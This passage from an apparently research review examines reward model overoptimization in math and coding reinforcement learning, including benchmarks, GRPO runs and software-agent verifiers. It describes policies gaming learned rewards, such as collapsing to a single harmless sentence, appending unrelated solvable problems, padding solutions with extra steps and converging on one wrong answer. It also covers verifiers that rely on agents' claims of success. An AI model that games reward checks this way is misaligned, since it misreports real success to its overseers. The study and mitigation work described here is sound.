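Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that larger proxies and more training data both help. In 2024, Kim and colleagues followed the same design with proxies trained on datasets of different sizes. Those trained on smaller datasets reached their peak reward at a lower KL distance, which agrees with the direction of the 2022 finding about data. The experiments didn't test whether the same holds for proxies trained on exact-answer labels.

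On size, the 2025 results point both ways. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did worse than the 7-billion one by either version of γ. Its best-of-64 accuracy was also lower in all four tests:

| Policy and problems | InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMATH, MATH500 | 46.0 | 41.6 |
| MetaMATH, Gaokao-math | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3, MATH500 | 45.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3, Gaokao-math | 24.6 | 19.2 |

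Each difference is less than two standard errors, and the four tests share their reward models and problems, so the results are only modest evidence that the larger model is worse. They still make a large, dependable benefit from size unlikely. In contrast, the 8-billion-parameter GRM model beat the 2-billion-parameter one in all four tests, by ten points on MATH500 with the MetaMATH policy, but the two are built on different base models (Llama 3 and Gemma).

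Differences in training seem to matter more than size. The eight reward models with 7 billion parameters range from 29.6 to 56.2 percent in best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500, almost the full spread of scores in the table. The worst of them, Beaver, was trained on a dataset of safety preferences, which probably contains little math.

*Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports how often reward models rated an incorrect GSM8K solution above a correct one. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest error rates, above 12 percent, while an 8-billion-parameter model stayed below 3.5 percent on solutions from Llama 3 policies. A second version of the 27-billion-parameter model did much better than the first. The reward model the researchers chose was the largest they name, with 70 billion parameters, so larger models were not necessarily worse.

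Skill at math may matter more than model size. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families as judges, using each model's own confidence as the reward. The models' scores on the MATH test set correlated at 0.83 with their scores on RewardMATH, which tests how well a judge chooses correct solutions. Larger models in a family tend to be better at math, so size could help by improving math skill. That would fit the larger Qwen3 verifier's advantage in the GSM8K tests of Dorner and colleagues.

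These results don't refute the 2022 finding, which came from proxies that shared one architecture and one source of labels. The ready-made reward models differ in both, and a smooth trend within one family can easily disappear in such a mixture. But for a developer choosing among published reward models, parameter count is a poor guide to how well a model will hold up on math.

### Why a standard benchmark missed the worst proxy

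Measuring γ for one reward model took over 500,000 inferences, so the team looked for a test that could predict it with fewer. The usual test was RewardBench, whose math part pairs a correct solution with a wrong one for each problem and counts how often the reward model scores the correct one higher. Across the reward models, these results explained only 3 percent of the variation in γ_oracle with the MetaMATH policy (r² = 0.032).

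The pairs were flawed because the correct solutions tended to be shorter than the wrong ones, so a reward model could score well by preferring brevity. People had written the correct solutions, which averaged 219 tokens, and a version of GPT-4 without preference training had written the wrong ones. OASST, the worst proxy in the table and the one that lowered accuracy in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, scored 95.1 percent. When the team had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step, at an average of 407 tokens, and left the wrong solutions unchanged, OASST's score fell to 20.2 percent.

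RewardMATH, a 2024 benchmark, sets one rewritten correct solution against nine wrong ones from various models. A reward model passes a problem only if it ranks the correct solution first. According to *AceMath* (2024), accuracy had exceeded 95 percent on the RewardBench pairs, but most reward models scored about 30 percent or less on RewardMATH, where random choice would give 10 percent.

In 2025 the team compared sixteen such designs. With GPT-4o rewrites as the correct solutions, r² with γ_oracle was 0.179 when they were paired with the old wrong solutions, 0.820 with one wrong solution drawn from a mix of models, and 0.936 with nine. Three correct and three wrong solutions from mixed sources gave an r² of 0.943. Restyling a single solution as concise, detailed or formatted text helped much less, because the variants were too similar.

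Rare mistakes are hard to cover, which is also a problem when extrapolating from small n. Nine varied wrong solutions cover more of them than one does, but the test will usually not include a mistake that appears once in a thousand samples.

### From best-of-n to reinforcement learning

The team then tested whether γ_gold and γ_oracle predict useful results, measured by exact-answer accuracy. Best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 correlated strongly with γ_oracle, but that was almost guaranteed, since γ_oracle summarizes a best-of-n accuracy curve on the same problems. Gaokao-math is a better test because its 390 problems, translated into English from the Chinese college entrance exam, played no part in measuring γ. For the thirteen proxies and the MetaMATH policy, Gaokao accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 with γ_oracle and 0.91 with γ_gold, so using the answer key instead of learned gold scores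 improved the prediction only slightly.

The team also trained the policies with PPO, using ten of the reward models for MetaMATH and nine for Llama, and reports an r² above 0.7 between γ and accuracy after training. However, the range of outcomes was narrow. MetaMATH scored between 26.0 and 30.2 percent on MATH500 after PPO, compared with 26.2 to 56.2 percent for best-of-64. The standard error of a single accuracy on 500 problems is about 2 points. The Skywork model, the best by a wide margin at choosing answers, led to 29.4 percent, the same as the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model.

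Kim and colleagues nevertheless warn against designing a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible. Across their sixteen designs, those that predicted γ better also predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. One design with an r² of about 0.9 for γ had only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached more than 0.83 for PPO. They call this a case of Goodhart's law and recommend using γ to check a benchmark rather than as the goal. The evidence for the downturn is weak because it rests on ten reward models. With that few, the 95 percent interval around an r² of 0.83 runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.96, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

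Theory supports the warning better. Kim and colleagues measure γ with best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of responses, while PPO also learns from the size of the rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. A benchmark could therefore match γ perfectly and still favor the wrong reward model for training.

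### How to isolate the effect of a learned gold

A cleaner experiment would label one set of solutions from a single policy with both the learned gold and the answer check. The researchers would train two proxies from the same starting weights, one on each set of labels. Each proxy would then choose among the same new samples at every n, and the researchers would score every choice with both the learned gold and the answer check. To make the two scores comparable, they could convert the learned gold's scores to pass or fail, with a cutoff that passes the same share of solutions as the answer check. If accuracy for the proxy trained on the learned gold's labels starts falling at a lower n than its learned score, the learned gold understates overoptimization. If that proxy's learned score falls while its accuracy keeps rising, the apparent overoptimization comes from the learned gold's own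 errors. The difference between the two proxies' accuracies would measure how much accuracy is lost by training on the learned gold's labels instead of exact answers.

The 2024 experiments of Kim and colleagues already contain two of these four curves, for proxies trained on a learned gold's labels and scored against both the learned gold and exact answers. The missing proxy is not hard to build. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) sampled eight solutions per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, checked them against known answers, and trained reward models on the results.

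## Reinforcement learning against learned rewards on math problems

Best-of-n can only choose among solutions the policy already writes, so a flaw in the reward model does little harm if the solutions that exploit it are very rare. Reinforcement learning can make such solutions the policy's usual output. Several teams have used reinforcement learning to train policies against learned rewards on math problems while tracking accuracy with an answer key.

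Most of them used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The policy writes a group of solutions to each problem, often 16, and each solution i gets a reward rᵢ. The update depends on the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely.

Suppose a problem is so hard that all 16 solutions are wrong. An answer check gives each of them 0, so the problem doesn't change the policy. A reward model gives them slightly different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores turns even tiny differences into an update of the usual size. Judged by the final answer, no solution deserved more credit than the others. On very hard problems, much of the training signal can therefore come from the reward model's errors.

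### A small policy on thirty hard problems

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition. The only reward came from a process reward model. One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, a smaller version of the gold model in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which ranked second to that gold model at choosing MATH500 answers.

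The Skywork model estimates the chance of success after each step, so the team used its score for the last step as the reward. The Qwen model is designed to find the first wrong step, so the team used its lowest step score.

With the Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 percent. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy dropped to 0. The paper's abstract combines the two runs, reporting rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 percent.

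By the end of the Qwen run, the policy's whole response was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematical error, so its lowest step score was perfect.

Best-of-n would also have picked this response if it had been among the samples. If the initial policy stopped after that sentence once in a million responses, a search over 1,024 samples would almost never include it. A policy that always gives this response is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the initial policy, and reinforcement learning can move the policy that far. This may explain how a reward model that chooses answers well can fail so quickly as a training reward.

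### How much of the reward was style

To find out how the policy had earned its reward from the Skywork model, Tiwari and colleagues had it solve the AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, and then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The original policy averaged a reward of 0.246 and the trained policy 0.641, but the trained policy's solutions averaged only 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent, which the paper attributes to style.

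The paper calls the other 57 percent the content component, but this component is not evidence of better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems hardly changed, so the content that remained after rephrasing may be more elaborate without being more correct.

The 43 percent is also uncertain because rephrasing might lower the score of any solution, and the team did not rephrase the original policy's solutions for comparison. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered the Skywork score by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that the effect is small. But that test used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, not the one the policy had trained against.

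### Whether accuracy could have risen

The paper gives no starting accuracy for the policy. With 30 problems, each correct answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the peak of 3 to 4 percent is about one solved problem. There was also no comparison run trained on the true answers to show how much this policy could learn from these problems.

A policy's accuracy can rise even when it starts low. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on exact answers, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 3.3 to 26.7 percent. However, 3.3 percent understates the policy's initial ability, since it could already solve 26.7 percent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. It also trained on 17,000 other problems.

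Learning depends on how often a group contains a success. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compared thirteen training settings and found in each that the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of problems or attempts. If a policy solves a problem with probability p per attempt, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

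If p is 1 percent, this probability is 15 percent, so a pass through 30 such problems would produce four or five successful groups. If p is 0.1 percent, it is 1.6 percent, or about one successful group in every two passes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing succeeds about 0.1 percent of the time.

A run rewarded for exact answers might therefore have raised accuracy, though perhaps slowly. It might even have done so by reinforcing lucky guesses, since the team measured accuracy on the same 30 problems it trained on. Without that run, a flat accuracy curve could reflect a harmful reward, a policy too weak for the problems, or both. The experiment shows that proxy and gold reward can diverge almost completely, but it does not test whether gold reward first rises and then falls.

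### A reward model that was given the answer

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 10,000 problems from the DeepMath dataset. The policy solved 54.6 percent of MATH500 before training, so its score had more room to rise or fall.

Their reward model, VerifyRM, had an unusually easy task because its input includes the correct answer, so it mainly has to judge whether a solution reaches that answer. The team trained it on 58,700 solutions for which a rule-based checker and another language model agreed about correctness. On a separate benchmark, it judged 89.4 percent of solutions correctly, while ordinary reward models without the answer judged only about half correctly.

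When VerifyRM was frozen, MATH500 accuracy rose to about 58 percent and then collapsed around step 120, just as the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. The table compares percent accuracy before training and after training with three kinds of reward.

| Policy and test | Before training | Rule-based answer check | Frozen reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH500 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 29.7 | 58.1 |
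| Qwen 1.5B, five-benchmark average | 54.6 | 57.5 | 29.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama 1B, MATH500 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 20.7 | 34.9 |
| Llama 1B, five-benchmark average | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |

Two of the paper's averages for the Qwen policy don't match the scores it reports. The average before training should be 54.6, not 54.9, and the average for the frozen reward model should be 29.2, not 38.9, so performance fell further than the paper's text suggests.

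This is overoptimization in the strict sense, and it occurred in reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The MATH500 score rose by about 3 points and then fell by 28. The proxy, VerifyRM, had the correct answer in its input, so the policy must have found solutions that VerifyRM wrongly accepted as matching that answer.

Stopping before step 120 would have kept almost all of the gain. By then, the policy had already reached about 58 percent accuracy, as high as the policy trained on the rule-based check.

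### Updating the reward model at every step

Hong and colleagues then updated the reward model throughout training. For each problem in a batch, they randomly picked one of the policy's solutions that the rule-based checker had accepted. A language model rewrote this solution to end in a wrong answer, and the checker confirmed that the answer was wrong. They then trained the reward model to score the original above the altered copy. If they couldn't construct such a pair, they skipped the problem for that update.

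This prevented the collapse. The training reward stayed around 0.5, and both policies finished above those trained on the rule-based check, though only by half a point on average. The checker may explain this lead, since it rejects many correct answers in unusual formats and the reward model can accept more of them.

The reason the updates worked is unclear. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, updating the reward model helped because the agents' exploits appeared in new clips and received low labels. Here, the policy's wrong solutions never entered the reward model's training data. Every negative example was an altered copy of a correct solution, because the team didn't trust the checker's rejections enough to use them as labels. The updates may have kept the reward model accurate on the policy's current style. They may also have changed the reward model's scores so often that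 no exploit earned high scores for long.

VerifyRM's benchmark accuracy is uninformative here because it stayed near 89.7 percent throughout the updates, and an average can hide the few errors that a policy exploits.

The 2022 paper predicted a higher peak as well as the absence of a collapse. Under its formula for refreshed proxies, k rounds make the peak k times as high and put it k times as far from the initial policy, measured in d. By step 120, the updated reward model had gone through roughly 120 rounds. Taken literally, the formula would turn the frozen run's gain of about 3 points into hundreds of points, which is impossible for an accuracy.

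The comparison also could not have shown a more modest version of this effect. Training on the rule-based check itself ended at 57.6 percent, so the frozen run had already reached about the most this training setup could achieve. The result supports the claim that refreshing prevents a decline, but it can't show whether refreshing raises the peak. Testing the formula would also require intermediate values of k and measurements of KL distance.

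### A frozen proxy losing accuracy

In *Cooper*, the failure of the frozen reward model shows up in the policy's accuracy. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, measured the proxy's own accuracy during training. Their method, PRIME, gives a reward for every token:

r(yₜ) = β log [ π_φ(yₜ | earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier tokens) ].

Here π_φ is a language model that serves as the reward model, π_ref is a reference model, and β is a scaling constant, which the team set to 0.05. The sum over all tokens is the solution's score. Training raises this score for solutions that the answer check accepts and lowers it for the rest. The reward model therefore needs no labels for individual steps, and the answer check can label every new solution with almost no extra work.

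The team started from a 7-billion-parameter math model and compared a frozen reward model with updated ones. They had trained the frozen model on 500,000 solutions from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. At intervals, they paired the policy's correct and wrong solutions and counted how often the reward model distinguished them. The frozen model's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the updated models' accuracy rose.

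The frozen model's weights stayed the same, so its accuracy must have fallen because the policy's solutions changed. Part of the reason may be that wrong solutions become harder to spot as a policy improves, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the updated models got better at the same task. The frozen model's decline is more direct evidence for the extremal account of 2022 than a falling gold curve alone, because it shows the proxy becoming less accurate as the policy changes.

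Updating the pretrained reward model also produced a better policy than keeping it frozen, although the paper shows this gap only in plots. PRIME always adds the exact-answer reward to the learned one, so the policy was never trained on the learned reward alone. This probably limited the damage from the frozen model, and it makes the experiment a weaker test of overoptimization than *Cooper*.

One result complicates the 2022 finding that more training data helps. The best reward model started as a copy of the initial policy and learned only from labels collected during the run. It beat the model trained on 500,000 extra solutions, even when the team updated both. Cui and colleagues suspect that the extra data did not match the policy's own solutions well. In 2022, the comparisons came from the same policy the researchers later optimized, so any additional data was relevant.

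Adding a learned reward to the exact-answer reward still helped. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 percent over seven math and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9 percent for the exact-answer reward alone.

### A learned reward that beat the true answers

Rahman and colleagues replaced the exact-answer reward entirely. Their best reward model is a process reward model with 14 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the solution. To label its training data, they had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times without seeing the answer, then took the majority vote on each step. They kept the reward model frozen during reinforcement learning and used its final verdict as the reward.

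The 7-billion-parameter policy trained on these verdicts averaged 41.1 percent on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, compared with 38 percent for the same policy trained on the true answers. Training on random rewards left the policy at 29.7 percent, its average before training.

The 60 AIME problems account for about nine-tenths of the learned reward's lead in the three-benchmark average. When the team averaged over 16 solutions per problem, the learned reward was ahead by 1.1 points on MATH-500, 4.0 on AIME 2024 and 6.9 on AIME 2025. A cautious reading is that the learned reward did about as well as the true answers and possibly better. Even on that reading, the result is very different from those for VerifyRM and the two reward models in *Reward Under Attack*.

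The written reasoning is the most likely explanation for this. Rahman and colleagues trained two other reward models of the same size, also on labels from the step-by-step vote. One judged each step without explaining why, and the policy trained with it reached 34.0 percent. The other gave only a final verdict, and its policy reached 33.5 percent. Both are below the 38 percent reached with the true answers.

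The ranking was reversed on ProcessBench, a standard benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. The reward model without written reasoning scored 67.5, and the one with reasoning scored 65.7. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, quick verdicts also did better than reasoning, but a learned judge measured the outcome. Math and story writing differ too much to say whether the learned judge was responsible.

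The reward model's strength may also have helped. It was twice the size of the policy, and its labels came from a model more than four times the policy's size, whereas VerifyRM was no larger than the policy it scored. But size alone isn't enough, since the Qwen reward model in *Reward Under Attack* was more than four times the size of the policy that exploited it within 100 steps.

A learned judge may also have an advantage over an answer check because it can reject a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues gave this explanation when a large model's verdicts produced better verifiers than exact-answer labels did. *ScalePRM* includes no experiment that isolates this effect.

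Training needed format rules that allowed a reward only if a solution had exactly one marked answer, one boxed expression and nothing after the answer. Without these rules, the reward from both step-judging models reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, and accuracy on the test problems fell to near zero. With the verdict-only model, the same collapse happened at about step 400. The policy had learned to attempt the given problem, then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model scored the appended solution and accepted the whole response.

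The format rules in the successful run closed the loophole that had ruined the runs without them. This was a manual repair to the reward, and it worked because the exploit was easy to recognize and a simple program could block it. The run therefore doesn't show that a frozen reward model is safe to use without such repairs.

### Rewards for individual steps

Using the step judgments directly created new loopholes. In one version, the reward for a correctly formatted solution was

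0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · verdict,

with a verdict of 1 for yes and 0 for no. The policy responded by splitting its work into more steps. For one problem, its solution grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270, with simple arithmetic spread over several lines.

Splitting a solution into more steps raises the reward only slightly. If one step is wrong, the first term is 0.379 for 19 steps and 0.390 for 39. But if all solutions in a group get the same verdict, they differ only in this term, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales that small difference up to the size of a full reward difference.

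Another version divided the reward for each step by the number of steps. The policy learned to put its whole solution in one step, which could then earn the full reward.

A third version used the step judgments only to decide which parts of a solution the verdict should affect. It reached 44.0 percent, the best result in the paper, but without a penalty on the number of steps, its solutions kept getting longer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a similar weakness in methods that value a step by summing the rewards that follow it. Errors in the individual scores accumulate, and the policy can exploit steps that get too much credit.

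### Why the majority vote collapsed

Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward without a separate judge. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and every solution with the most common answer got a reward. At first, accuracy matched that from training on the true answers. After 150 steps it collapsed, because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

This reward increases with agreement among the solutions. If nine of 16 solutions give the correct answer and the rest disagree with one another, the average reward is 9/16, or 0.56. If all 16 give the same wrong answer, it is 1. If training had only strengthened the answer that was most common at the start, accuracy should have leveled off near that of a majority vote. The collapse suggests that the policy also abandoned correct answers it had been giving.

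The successful reward model also depended on majority votes, but those votes came from a different model before training began. The policy could find errors in those judgments but not change them. When the policy's own solutions decided the vote, it could change which answers were rewarded by changing the answers it gave.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Researchers could use math problems to test the 2022 finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. They would train against one learned reward with several penalty weights, then plot exact-answer accuracy against KL distance to see whether all the runs follow one curve. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

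The runs described so far provide little evidence about the effect of a KL penalty. PRIME used no penalty, and *Cooper* and *ScalePRM* used a single weight of 0.001, which multiplies a divergence measured per token. A policy that had moved by one nat on every token of a 500-token solution would be 500 nats from its reference, yet the penalty term would be only 0.001, while the advantages in each group have a standard deviation of 1. In *Cooper*, the algorithm as printed also resets the reference to the current policy at every iteration, so the penalty wouldn't pull the policy back toward its starting point.

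Researchers who train on exact answers often omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, drops it on the grounds that such models need to move far from their starting point. It also replaces the reward model with a rule-based answer check to avoid reward hacking. It therefore can't be used to test how the penalty affects overoptimization of a reward model, since it has neither.

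*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) comes closer because it varies the penalty and reports true accuracy. However, its reward comes from a check that also accepts some exploits, not from a learned model. In a setting where training without a penalty suppressed the exploits, raising the penalty weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 over ten seeds.

The usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why:

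π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the initial policy and β is the penalty weight. All accepted responses have the same reward, so they keep the proportions they had under π₀. If a tenth of the accepted responses were exploits at the start, a tenth still are at the optimum. This is helpful only if training without the penalty would have increased that share.

The loss of accuracy doesn't contradict the early-stopping claim. The run without a penalty may have passed through 0.821 on its way up, in which case stopping it early would have given the same result. Checking this would require plotting the whole of each run against KL distance.

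Comparing penalty weights between papers is also risky, because how strongly a given weight restrains the model depends on the training setup. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, training with a KL penalty weight of 1 and dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation lost about as much as training with neither. With one success in a group of 16, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the division makes the reward about four times as large relative to the penalty.

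The evidence on open-ended language tasks is mixed. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Early stopping would have the same effect on a run that had passed its peak.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found a difference that early stopping doesn't readily explain. On a summarization task, it compared weakening the KL penalty over time with keeping the penalty's weight β constant and periodically resetting the reference to the current policy. In theory, the two methods have the same optimum, because the best policy after i rounds of resetting is proportional to π₀ · exp(i·r/β), which is also the optimum for a penalty of weight β/i toward the initial policy π₀. In practice, weakening the penalty beat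 a fixed penalty but did not match resetting. Training for longer between resets also gave more gold reward at a given KL distance. If every penalized run followed the same curve, the gold reward at a given distance would not depend on the time between resets.

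## Program-writing models judged by hidden tests

Researchers can grade a program by running unit tests on it, without having a correct program to compare it with. The policy writes the program from a description of what the program should do, without access to the tests. The proxy scores programs without access to the tests or their results. Researchers run the tests only afterwards to measure the outcome, so the hidden test suite serves as the gold reward. They usually count a program as correct only if it passes every test.

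The test suite works as a gold reward only while it stays hidden. A policy that had access to the tests could write a program that returns the expected outputs for those inputs and fails on all others. A proxy that received the test results would be copying the gold reward, as the Seaquest reward models did with the score display.

APPS, a set of algorithmic programming problems, has an average of 34 tests per problem. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from issues reported in real Python projects, has about 130 tests per task. About nine of these fail until someone fixes the issue, and most of the others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

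### Verifiers that choose among an agent's attempts

A software agent is a language model that works in a code repository over many turns, reading files, running commands and editing code, until it submits a change called a patch. Several teams have trained verifiers to pick the best of k attempts at the same task, and then used hidden tests to check the chosen patch.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, trained a verifier to read the record of an attempt and estimate the probability that it had succeeded. They labeled the training data, 1,318 successful attempts and as many failures, with test suites from 11 projects that don't appear in SWE-bench. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained the same kind of verifier and used it to choose among up to 26 attempts. *SWE-World* (2026) compares a newer verifier with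 those from R2E-Gym and OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, using attempts by a single agent.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench.

| Verifier | Agent | One attempt | Best of k | Largest k | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, 32B | SWE-Gym | 20.6 | 32.0 | 16 | still rising |
| R2E-Gym, 14B | R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 42.8 | 26 | levels off early |
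| R2E-Gym, 14B | SWE-World | 55.0 | 59.4 | 8 | levels off around k = 5 |
| OpenHands, 32B | SWE-World | 55.0 | 59.6 | 8 | fluctuates from k = 3 |
| SWE-World, 32B | SWE-World | 55.0 | 68.2 | 8 | still rising |

None of these curves shows a clear decline. But even choosing among 26 attempts gives a KL distance of only about 2.3 nats, less than half the distance at which accuracy peaked on GSM8K. Sampling many more attempts would take a lot of compute. The successful attempts that Pan and colleagues collected for training averaged about 19,000 tokens, so drawing 400 attempts of that length for each of 500 tasks would take 3.8 billion tokens.

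Both verifiers also fell well short of a perfect one. With 16 attempts, the SWE-Gym agent solved 42.8 percent of the tasks at least once, so its verifier achieved about half the gain that a perfect verifier would have. The R2E-Gym agent solved 64.4 percent at least once in 26 attempts, and its verifier achieved just over a quarter of the possible gain. Dorner and colleagues' formula for best-of-n predicts this kind of plateau when the highest-scoring attempts are correct more often than average but not always.

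### Fitting a curve to sixteen attempts

Pan and colleagues did fit a curve, and report that the success rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of k. They did not fit the 2022 formula, and their data could not have tested it. If one draws d(α − βd) through their gains of 9.2 points at k = 8 and 11.4 points at k = 16, β comes out slightly negative, so the curve has no peak at all. If the gain at k = 16 had been 10.4 points, the same calculation would put the peak at about 200 attempts. The standard error of a success rate on 500 tasks is about 2 points, so the data are compatible with either curve. (The calculation treats all attempts as draws from one policy, although the team sampled the first attempt with less randomness than the others.)

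### Verifier size and training data

Pan and colleagues also varied the size of the proxy, training verifiers of 7 and 32 billion parameters for a different kind of agent that follows a fixed workflow. They tested these verifiers on 300 easier SWE-bench tasks. With the smaller verifier, results stopped improving after k = 4, whether the attempts came from a 7-billion-parameter agent or a 32-billion one. The larger verifier was still improving results at k = 8.

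This agrees with the 2022 finding that larger proxies help, and with the GSM8K tests in which a larger Qwen3 verifier outperformed a smaller one only as n grew. Two sizes are too few to show whether the benefit grows smoothly with the logarithm of size. If each verifier was trained on attempts by an agent of its own size, the verifiers also differed in training data. The experiment also can't show whether policy size affects where the peak occurs, because no peak appeared.

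Size doesn't explain the differences between the verifiers in *SWE-World*, since the OpenHands verifier had as many parameters as the best one but did no better than the 14-billion-parameter verifier. *SWE-World* credits its own verifier's lead to writing out its verification steps, while the other two only produce a score. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that written reasoning made a reward model much more useful for training on math. But the verifiers in *SWE-World* also differ in their training data, and the R2E-Gym verifier was judging a different agent from the one it had learned from.

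The verifier's training data clearly mattered in SWE-Gym. A verifier trained only on attempts by stronger models, Claude and GPT-4o, leveled off at a success rate of about 22 percent. One trained only on the agent's own attempts did somewhat better, and one trained on a mixture of the two reached 27 percent at k = 8. The 2022 experiment varied only the amount of data, while SWE-Gym changed the source and may have changed the amount too, since the team had 443 successful attempts from the stronger models and 875 from the agent.

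Changing the training method had an effect similar in size to some of these. When the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole verifier, the success rate at k = 8 rose from 27.2 to 29.8 percent. They suggest that this limited overfitting. With about 2,600 training examples, a 32-billion-parameter verifier can easily memorize details that don't carry over to new tasks, so a larger proxy may need a more restrained training method to benefit from its size.

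### What the verifier reads

A verifier for software agents is usually given the whole record of the work, including the agent's written thoughts, whereas a verifier for math problems is given a solution. When Jain and colleagues trained a software verifier on final patches alone, the success rate at k = 26 fell from 42.8 to 37.6 percent. They conclude that the verifier trained on the full record relies heavily on cues such as the agent's thoughts. For one wrong patch that it accepted, its attention was concentrated on passages where the agent declared the fix a success.

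The numbers support this conclusion only weakly. Besides the agent's thoughts, the record contains the output of commands and tests that the agent ran, which is legitimate evidence about whether the patch works. A verifier that apparently had the record without the thoughts still reached 41.4 percent, so losing the rest of the record caused most of the drop. High attention to a passage also doesn't prove that the passage determined the verdict.

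Larger searches or reinforcement learning could exploit a verifier that gives weight to an agent's claims of success. Jain and colleagues reduced the verifier's influence by combining it with tests. They trained another model to write new tests for each task, and ran the project's existing tests to reject patches that broke working code.

Choosing patches by the number of generated tests they passed leveled off at 43.7 percent, about the same as the learned verifier. For most tasks, fewer than 20 percent of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones. In a small share of tasks, up to 10 percent of the generated tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

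Combining the two did much better than using either alone, reaching 51.0 percent. The combined method kept only the patches with the highest verifier scores, ranked these by tests passed, and used the verifier's score to break ties. Like the random pick among accepted math solutions, this relies less on the verifier's ranking at the top. The combination reached 49.8 percent even without the initial cut, so most of the gain came from combining two proxies with different weaknesses.

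### A helpfulness reward and falling contest scores

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than choosing among 26 attempts can. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on training its reasoning model of that name, describes a case in which coding performance fell as a learned reward rose.

DeepSeek used rule-based checks to reward math and code because it had found that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. For general requests, which have no such checks, it trained a reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared each pair of responses to non-reasoning questions four times, with the order randomized. The team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favor long ones.

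An appendix in the revised paper plots the reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declines. The team measures this performance by running the model's programs on expert-written test cases for problems from ten contests, so the gold reward comes from a program. In one paragraph, the appendix attributes the decline to biases or errors in the helpfulness model, but it gives no numbers in the text and does not identify the training run or state whether performance rose before it fell.

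Another possible explanation is that training on general requests weakened coding skill, even if the responses to those requests were becoming more helpful. In the final training recipe, code problems kept their rule-based reward, and the helpfulness model scored only general requests. If the plotted run used the same arrangement, the helpfulness model never scored a contest program. Repeating the run with the same prompts but a different reward for the general requests could separate the two explanations.

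DeepSeek responded by using the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. This amounts to early stopping, but without a published curve one can't tell how close 400 steps came to the point where performance starts to fall.

### Answers that people approve and answers that are right

A learned helpfulness model is a proxy for human judgment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured human judgment directly and compared it with programmatic ground truth before and after PPO training. Only one of their two tasks had a learned reward.

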